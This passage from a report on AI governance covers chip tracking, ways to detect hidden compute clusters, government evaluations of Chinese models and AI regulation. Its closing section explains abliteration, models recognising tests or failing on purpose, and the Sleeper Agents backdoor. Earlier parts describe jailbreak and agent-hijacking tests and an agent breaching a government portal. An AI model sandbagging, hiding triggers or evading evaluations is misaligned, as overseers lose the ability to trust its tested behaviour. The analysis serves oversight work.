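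Servers are harder to control once they leave the factory. Bloomberg found servers with Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre, and Gigabyte confirmed that it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia, according to Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Gigabyte's sales records correctly identified the first buyer, but the servers had since moved to Shanghai.

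### Searching from outside

Sales records are still the best place to start. Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. No hidden cluster could be larger than that, but about a thousand chips would be enough to break MIRI's limit.

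Investigators may also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI has located data centres that hold only about 15% of the 20.2 million chips, though it looked only for large data centres. Data centres need many specialised components besides chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests using the public statements and private documents of those components' suppliers to find undeclared sites.

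#### Satellites, heat and electricity

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outside the building, so a large cluster is hard to disguise as a warehouse. The descriptions of cooling equipment below come from Koopmanschap and Barten. The last column assumes, as before, that an H100 averages 40% of its top speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
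|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | A very large cooling plant | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on a hospital or supermarket | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning, on a cluster that fits in a 12-metre container | 290 days |

The cooling equipment for a cluster of 10,000 chips looks out of place, because the cluster fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres and only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A cluster of 1,000 chips can't be spotted this way.

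In 2025 Joshua Clymer tested a program that picks out data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample but missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 chips rests on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may do much better, but the figure applies to data centres whose owners are not hiding them.

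Satellites cannot reliably find every cluster that could break the limit in MIRI's treaty. A cluster of 1,000 chips could break it in a month, yet it is a tenth of the size at which detection becomes reliable. This gap is likely to grow. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that chips' computing per watt improves about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, a 10 MW site that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today could hold 41,000 in three years and look the same from above.

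Electricity records can help reveal an AI cluster, because it draws a steady load day and night, whereas most businesses use less when they close. But refrigerated warehouses, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines also draw a steady load. The United States alone has at least 137 large cryptocurrency mines, some of which use up to 500 MW. An uncooperative government would also withhold its power companies' records, and it could give a secret site its own power station.

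Small clusters are also hard to find because inspectors must rule out so many ordinary buildings. Suppose a country has a million businesses that each use about as much electricity as a 100-chip cluster, one of them is hiding such a cluster, and a test of their records wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. Inspectors would have about 10,000 false alarms to investigate for one real case. A test with a low false-alarm rate can therefore be almost useless unless some other clue narrows the search.

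#### Spies and whistleblowers

Information about a country's computing power can come from spies, whistleblowers and people interviewed by international inspectors. Scher and Thiergart rate the use of these human sources as highly feasible and ready within a year. Most other verification methods need more development.

A secret project is more likely to be exposed if more people work on it. Suppose that each worker has a 2% chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of exposure within the year is then 64% with 50 workers and 18% with ten. The real chance per worker would depend heavily on the country. A worker who fears prison is less likely to talk, and a secret programme would presumably choose loyal staff and tell most of them very little.

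Money may persuade some people to report violations. In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines collected from people who break American export controls, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill still needed to pass the House. It would be most useful against smugglers and dealers whose assets an American court can reach, because whistleblowers would get nothing from a fine that a foreign government refuses to pay.

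#### Combining the methods

Several weak detection methods can be fairly strong in combination. If satellites, supply records and human sources each had a 40% chance of finding a particular site, and their failures were unrelated, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 78%. In practice, the failures are often related. A government that puts a cluster underground makes it harder to find from both satellites and aircraft, and instruments that detect the digging may not distinguish a data centre from any other tunnel.

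Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most sites with 10,000 or more chips if nobody were hiding them. If someone were hiding them, sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might go undetected, although the largest would be hard to hide. They stress that this estimate is very uncertain because researchers have hardly studied deliberate concealment.

### What the chip maker can build in

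A chip maker could add functions that still work after a chip has reached a country that does not cooperate. The simplest is a location check, in which a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A reply that fast to a server in Singapore would rule out mainland China, but a server in Hong Kong could not be used to tell whether the chip was in Hong Kong or just across the border in Shenzhen.

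The chip's owner can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is near the server, provided no other device can imitate the chip. No reply is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, because the chip may be broken, switched off or in another country. Location checks are better at revealing that chips are missing than at finding them, but a supplier can stop selling to a customer whose chips keep disappearing.

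#### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia already has such a system, called Fleet Intelligence. It estimates where chips are by combining data from them with measurements of network delay, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Customers install the software themselves, and doing so was optional when Nvidia first released it. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, therefore judged it unlikely to do much against smuggling.

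On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the software compulsory for neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. They will have to supply their chips' locations for American government audits. The software covered just over 100,000 chips at the time, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count.

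Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software supports three generations of chips. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), it can also confirm cryptographically that a chip is genuine on the two newest generations, but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. TecnoAndroid adds that the number of chips covered does not measure how well the system prevents smuggling, and that a chip's location does not show who is using it, which matters when Chinese companies rent chips abroad.

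Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery. But it has not said what will happen to a customer who fails to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

#### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to making some form of tracking compulsory for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. The act had not become law at the time of that report, but it probably will, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

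A version from June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), shows how the act might work. The Commerce Department would have a year to require a security mechanism for every advanced data-centre chip that a company exports or moves within a foreign country. The mechanism could be a signal-based location check, a periodic inspection, or a statement from a trusted American company that all its chips are accounted for. The department could keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, and demand a report when a check fails or somebody appears to have tampered with it.

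The same text does not authorise the department to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs new hardware. The department could waive the rules if they put American companies at too great a disadvantage. The rules would not apply to chips inside the United States, so they would give China no assurance about American developers. A treaty that binds both countries would need a system that both could use.

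In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the location-check requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private that they could of course do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. But Nvidia's decision three weeks later to require its own tracking software supports his account.

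A more serious weakness is that the department could choose the easiest option. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an owner who knows the date could bring the chips back beforehand. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the criticism is sound, and nuclear inspectors have long made surprise visits for the same reason.

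#### Chips that limit their own use

Some researchers want chips that can prevent a forbidden training run as well as help to reveal one. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe several designs:

- A compute cap would limit how many operations a chip can contribute to a training run.
- Offline licensing would let a chip do a certain amount of work and then stop until its owner obtained a new licence. The chip would not need an internet connection.
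- A fixed set would let a chip exchange data quickly only with a small group of others, so that owners could run models but could not easily join thousands of chips to train one.

The fixed set is attractive because it separates training from ordinary use without anyone reading the owner's code. But Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanisms that change the hardware are not ready for use. These mechanisms would also not affect the millions of chips that companies have already sold.

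Foster plans to propose compulsory licences for advanced chips in 2027. Such a law would give the licensing government great power over every country that bought the chips. Beijing, already wary of the H200, would have a much stronger reason to refuse a chip that Washington could shut off. Other countries might then prefer Chinese chips without such controls. A licence issued jointly by several governments would be easier to accept, but those governments would have to agree on when to withhold it.

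### What changes if a country lets inspectors in

A cooperating state could register all its large clusters and let inspectors check the register against a random sample of the chips on site. If 1% of the registered chips were missing, a sample of 300 serial numbers would include at least one missing chip 95% of the time, and the odds would be almost the same for a building with 10,000 chips as for one with 100,000. Baker and colleagues also suggest borrowing a method from nuclear inspectors, who check a site's design for hidden rooms. Data centres already have security cameras, which inspectors could adapt to show whether anyone had removed or tampered with a chip.

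Checking what the chips are computing is harder. Inspectors could repeat some of the work themselves. The developer would record the code, the data and intermediate versions of the model, and inspectors would choose a short stretch of the work at random, run it again on chips they trust and compare the results. If the records account for all of a cluster's time, the cluster had no time for a secret run. Inspectors could also measure the cluster's electricity use and the traffic between its chips, which differ between kinds of work. These checks could reveal less of a company's code than a full inspection would.

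Koopmanschap and Barten think a combination of such methods is enough for chips at a monitored site. If inspectors still have doubts, they can ask for the power to be cut and verify that the chips stay off. But the individual tools have unsolved problems, and their analysis does not cover how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

The same study sorted the measures in eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. The proposals focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones, even though hidden chips are the harder problem as the training threshold falls. Even excellent inspections of declared sites would not help much if a government could keep other chips elsewhere.

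### How far the comparison with uranium holds

Supporters of compute monitoring often compare chips with uranium. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and a frontier model needs a large number of advanced chips. In both cases the key ingredient is expensive and hard to make, and inspectors can count it. For highly enriched uranium, the International Atomic Energy Agency sets the amount at which it cannot rule out a bomb at 25 kilograms of uranium-235. A treaty could likewise set the number of missing chips that should trigger an investigation.

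Undeclared nuclear facilities have also been hard to find. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites but did not find its secret enrichment programme. The agency later drew up a protocol that gives its inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. In 2002 an Iranian exile group exposed the enrichment plant Iran was building at Natanz. These cases support the emphasis on human sources and suggest that a hidden data centre might operate for years before anyone exposed it.

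Finding chips may be harder still, because they leave no residue, whereas inspectors can wipe a surface and find microscopic particles of enriched uranium long after the rest has been removed. Inspectors can also measure how enriched a sample is to distinguish reactor fuel from material for a bomb. The same chip can train a model and answer customers' questions, and nothing on it shows afterwards which it did unless someone kept a record. The two uses also overlap, because in reinforcement learning a model produces huge numbers of trial answers, much as it would for customers.

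A chip treaty would also begin with more than 20 million advanced chips already in use, some with unknown owners. This problem would shrink over time because chips fail and become outdated, whereas uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years. If owners of a million hidden chips lost a fifth of those remaining each year and could not replace them, about 330,000 would be left after five years. But more efficient algorithms could make the remaining chips more useful.

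Making advanced chips is much harder than enriching uranium, which Pakistan and North Korea have both done, so a chip ban is easier to enforce against most countries than a uranium ban. China is the main exception because it already makes some AI chips, and no foreign company can count them or add a location check.

Developers can also split a training run across many sites connected by a network. Each of ten sites with 1,000 chips would be too small for satellites to identify reliably, and monitors would have to work out that all ten belonged to one project. The slower connections between sites make training less efficient than in one large cluster, but researchers are finding ways to train with less communication.

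### What monitoring adds to a promise

With monitoring, Anthropic's rivals would not have to take its word that it had delayed its next training run. Independent inspectors could check activity on the clusters that Anthropic owns or rents and confirm that none was carrying out a run of that size, without requiring the company to publish its code. The same system could expose a company that announced a pause but kept training.

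This would be most useful between developers who would each pause if they knew that the others had. A developer in a country that refused inspections could not offer the same proof, even if it wanted to. Outsiders could still notice a very large new data centre there, and a developer could promise to pause only as long as none appeared. Outsiders would be much less likely to notice a cluster of 1,000 chips.

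Someone also has to act on what the inspectors find, a step Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze. If the violator is a cloud company in Malaysia, Nvidia could stop supplying it. But if satellites show a forbidden cluster in a nuclear-armed state that never signed the treaty, other governments would still have to decide how to respond, even with better pictures of the site.

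## Can testing standards influence developers who promised nothing?

Counting a developer's chips gives outsiders a rough idea of how large a model it could train, but they have to test the model to learn what it can do. If the developer has published the weights, they can do this without asking, whether or not it has promised anything. The American government has tested two models from Moonshot AI, the Chinese start-up that appears on none of the four lists of signatories.

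A test can influence a developer who promised nothing if customers or regulators insist on good results, or if so many rivals publish their results that a developer who publishes none looks careless. The test does not by itself make anyone change a model.

### Testing a model without permission

Most of the American tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which succeeded the US AI Safety Institute. President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan gave it the job of evaluating leading Chinese models and publishing the results. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

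In September 2025 CAISI, which is part of the standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model answers what it would normally refuse. The American models answered 8%. The testers also tried agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were about 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow those instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away passwords.

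CAISI (2025) next tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. Kimi agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese but 7% when asked in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of this agreement.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports results on hacking, agent security and safeguards, three areas where Z.ai had published none. The testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on their own servers. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but none of ten tasks that required it to develop a working attack on a known software flaw, step by step. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it, a much better result than DeepSeek's.

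The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking too. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) describes two kinds of test. In one, a model gets five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, some of which a data analyst might manage while others need an expert. In the other, it attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines, in 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier, and got as far into the network as a model from almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

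The British and American governments tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the test on the same simulated network, where it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

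K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, all ten attempts would fail about 35% of the time, so the testers could easily have concluded that K3 could not do it. At that rate, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 65% of the time. The simulated network had no defenders, however, so real companies should be harder targets.

#### What "eight months behind" means

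CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. It used a method from school exams that estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty from the pupils' answers, with models as the pupils and tasks as the questions. If a model has capability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is 50% when θ equals δ. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then looks for an American model with similar capability and compares the two models' release dates.

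CAISI scores capability in points, and each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as high, so it should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models only two months old. CAISI attributes the difference between those results and its own to the choice of tests. It chose its tests before seeing any results, and two of them use problems that developers could not have trained on. Scale AI's head of policy told FedScoop that governments need such private tests because models "overfit" to widely available ones, meaning they learn the test rather than the skill.

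CAISI is not neutral. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI", according to NIST, and said they showed why relying on foreign AI is dangerous. A Chinese developer could reasonably suspect CAISI of looking hardest for faults in Chinese products. But anybody can download the same weights and repeat the public tests. CAISI has also reported results that favour Chinese models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro's low cost. AISI's results for GLM-5.2 on short hacking tasks agree with CAISI's.

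This kind of testing depends on the developer choosing to publish its model's weights. CAISI could measure the full abilities of closed American models only by testing versions with some of the safeguards switched off, which it has to get from the developers. A foreign company that kept its weights secret could refuse to provide such a version. Outsiders could still test the model as ordinary customers, but the company could close their accounts.

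### Does a bad result change anything?

Z.ai's behaviour is the best sign that outside tests have some influence. CAISI noted that the company had reported no hacking scores for GLM-5.2. Five weeks later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and published its scores on two hacking tests, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. One was ExploitBench, which CAISI had used. But high hacking scores are also good advertising, and Z.ai was promoting GLM-5.3 as a rival to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber defence, so the timing doesn't show whether CAISI influenced the decision to publish them.

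Bad test results do not seem to have deterred many customers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, because the models are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. The finding came more than a year after the warnings about DeepSeek, though even more businesses might have used Chinese models without those warnings. The committee also found much of this use hard to track, and a company that doesn't know which model is inside a product it buys cannot act on a bad test result.

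Governments do not necessarily act on the results either. Evaluations have consistently put Chinese models months behind American ones, which could make American officials more willing to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher at GovAI, describes asking on a visit to Washington how large a lead would be enough and finding that nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks the obstacle is mostly anxiety about China, which more evaluations will not relieve.

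AISI uses the results more modestly, to tell defenders roughly how long they have before attackers can download a model as good at hacking as today's best.

### Selling in the European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, whatever the company has promised and wherever it is based. Publishing weights that Europeans can download counts as doing so. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of these models must red-team and otherwise test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but not from these duties.

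The duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance.

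A voluntary code of practice sets out one way for developers to meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Meta refused to sign it in 2025, and no large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Developers that don't sign must still obey the Act and show the European Commission by some other means that they do. A company therefore gains much less by refusing to sign the code than by refusing to make the White House or Seoul commitments.

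Some of the developers it is most important to regulate could escape the EU AI Act. DeepSeek's V3, for example, took less than a third of the compute at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model trained with less compute as risky, but it has to justify the decision. A developer with no staff or assets in Europe might also ignore a fine. A company that gives its model weights away has little to fear from losing European customers, and an order to withdraw a model cannot delete the copies that people have already downloaded.

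A developer could also use its licence to exclude Europe. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that builds such a model into a product for Europeans takes on the developer's duties. That gives European companies a good reason to avoid models whose makers will not help them comply. A contested fine could take years to get through the EU's courts, so it is too early to know how the powers work against a foreign developer that resists.

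### When a state makes the promise compulsory

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, but American states have written them into law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar requirements from January 2027.

| Law | Whom the main duties cover | Start | Largest fine |
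|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (systemic-risk duties) | Any developer on the EU market whose model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or that the Commission designates | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and annual revenue above $500 million | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York | Large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | January 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |

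A large developer that breaks its own framework also breaks California's law, and the state can fine it without proving that it deceived a customer. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within a day if lives are in immediate danger.

California's law requires every large developer to write a framework and follow it, but lets each developer decide how much to promise. The law sets no level of danger at which work must stop, and a developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A framework may therefore include a competitor clause.

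The revenue limit excludes some important developers. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million and says it has doubled every year since 2022. Another doubling would still leave it below half the $500 million limit. Yet in October 2026, Z.ai had the best open-weight model for hacking. Alibaba and Tencent earn far more than $500 million, but California's main duties would apply to them only if they also trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, about 30 times the compute DeepSeek used for V3.

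State laws may not last either. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of light regulation.

### Do Chinese developers test and publish?

Most large Chinese developers promised in December 2024 to red-team their models before release and to disclose what the models can and cannot do. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results from nine leading Chinese companies. Of the 857 models it counted that were released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, only 31 had a published safety result specific to that model, and only nine had one by the day of release.

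These figures do not show that the companies broke their commitments. The count starts years before the commitments were made, and with about 95 releases per company, many must be minor versions that nobody would test from scratch. The companies may also have tested models privately, since they promised to red-team them but not to publish the results. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers.

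It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of all three of the dangers that worry researchers most: hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. American companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models, but their example seems to have had limited influence.

The Chinese government has not required it either. According to SemiAnalysis, China's AI Safety Governance Framework lists dangers such as models that deceive their evaluators or hide their abilities, but imposes no duties that depend on what a model can do. China's binding rules mostly concern applications and their effects on users.

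#### Z.ai's two-week delay

GLM-5.3 is the most promising exception. In August 2026 its developer, Z.ai, said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying the release of a model's weights (ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)).

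Z.ai has the longest record of safety promises of any Chinese developer and signed at Seoul as well as in China, so its delay is weak evidence about companies like Moonshot. The delay was also a small sacrifice, because after two weeks Z.ai permanently gave up control over who could use its model. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, make organisations register before using the models most capable of hacking, and can later cut them off.

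The safeguards were still weak when outsiders tested them. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks it was given by the security firm Irregular. The model completed three of 13 complex attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. Anthropic found that fairly simple techniques got round the safeguards. In its tests, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. However, Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open weights are dangerous.

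### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers usually see a model when it is finished or nearly finished. An embedded evaluator would work inside the company with continuing access, and could examine a model during training or while only staff can use it. Anthropic committed to such evaluators in September 2026, as the first step in Amodei's plan for slowing frontier AI development, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

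Evaluators who see only the models a company chooses to show them could miss a dangerous one. If the company picks, pays and can dismiss them, they have a reason not to offend it, as the auditors in the White House accord do. They would be more useful if somebody else chose them and they could warn the government without the company's approval.

Embedded evaluators would mainly help check whether a developer is keeping a promise. For example, they could have told OpenAI's rivals whether its August pause was real. They could work inside DeepSeek or Moonshot only if those companies invited them. The practice could still spread to other companies the way safety frameworks did. Those began as one developer's own policy, became a shared promise at Seoul, and then became a legal duty in California.

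### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Neither a European fine nor a California law can apply to a government's own AI programme. The two governments that matter most have started to talk, but they have put very little of what they have agreed in writing.

After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI. Stan (2026) quotes the passage in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* and notes that the next exchange was due by November. The two countries could discuss how they test their models, and comparing methods would be an easy way to begin on shared standards. But the passage does not require either side to reveal a method or a result. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that the dialogue must not "drift toward global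 governance".

The fact sheet also announced a channel for AI incidents but did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Still, the two countries need such a channel. The Indian Express reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government health portals. If the agent had breached a Chinese ministry instead, Beijing might have taken it for a deliberate attack, and a quick call could have prevented a crisis.

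Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Rediff (2026) reports both this and a vaguer account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Xinhua's account does not mention the military. According to VOA, none of the written statements released after the talks include the agreement Bessent described.

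Singer notes that Xi and President Biden had earlier agreed that a human should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is right, the new understanding covers far more, but neither government has published wording that anyone could hold it to.

Muhammad Amir, a researcher in international relations, thinks such rules can work without trust. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, he argues that a pause fails as soon as one side suspects the other of cheating, whereas a crisis channel and human control of weapons benefit each side whatever the other does. Human control, for example, first protects the army that adopts it, because its machines can't start a war without permission.

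He is probably right about the channel, because a government loses little by answering a call. Human control of weapons is more doubtful. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. An army that waits for a human decision may lose to one that does not, so both have a reason to cheat. No outside tester could tell from a missile launch whether a person had made the decision.

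### What tests miss

Someone with the weights of a model can undo the safeguards that testers measured. One method, abliteration, finds the pattern inside a model that makes it refuse and removes it. CAISI tested no altered models, so its results show only how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2 by prompting it. Misusing a model through prompts often takes little skill. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers just asked again a few times. The EU's rules do not solve the problem of removed safeguards. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who alters a model generally becomes responsible for it as a developer only if the change takes more than a third of the original training compute, and removing safeguards takes far less.

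Models can also recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models a mix of test and real conversations. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test conversation as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. A model that can tell the difference could behave well during tests and badly afterwards, or hide an ability by failing on purpose. A successful attack in a test therefore proves that the model can carry one out, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that it can't.

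A developer could deliberately train a model to misbehave only under conditions that testers are unlikely to try. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and code with hidden flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have found nothing wrong. The House Homeland Security Committee similarly warns that Chinese models may differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. The experiment shows that hidden triggers are possible, but not that any Chinese developer has used one.

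Scoring only for right answers can also hide bad behaviour. Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce computer code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and got the right answers, according to The Straits Times.

These problems all concern models that testers can obtain, but companies often use their best models internally for months before release, and these models may help build their successors. California requires its largest developers to give state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU's AI Act largely excludes models not yet on the market and exempts military uses entirely. If an army trains a model and keeps it on its own servers, outsiders can't download the weights and have no regulator to ask about it.
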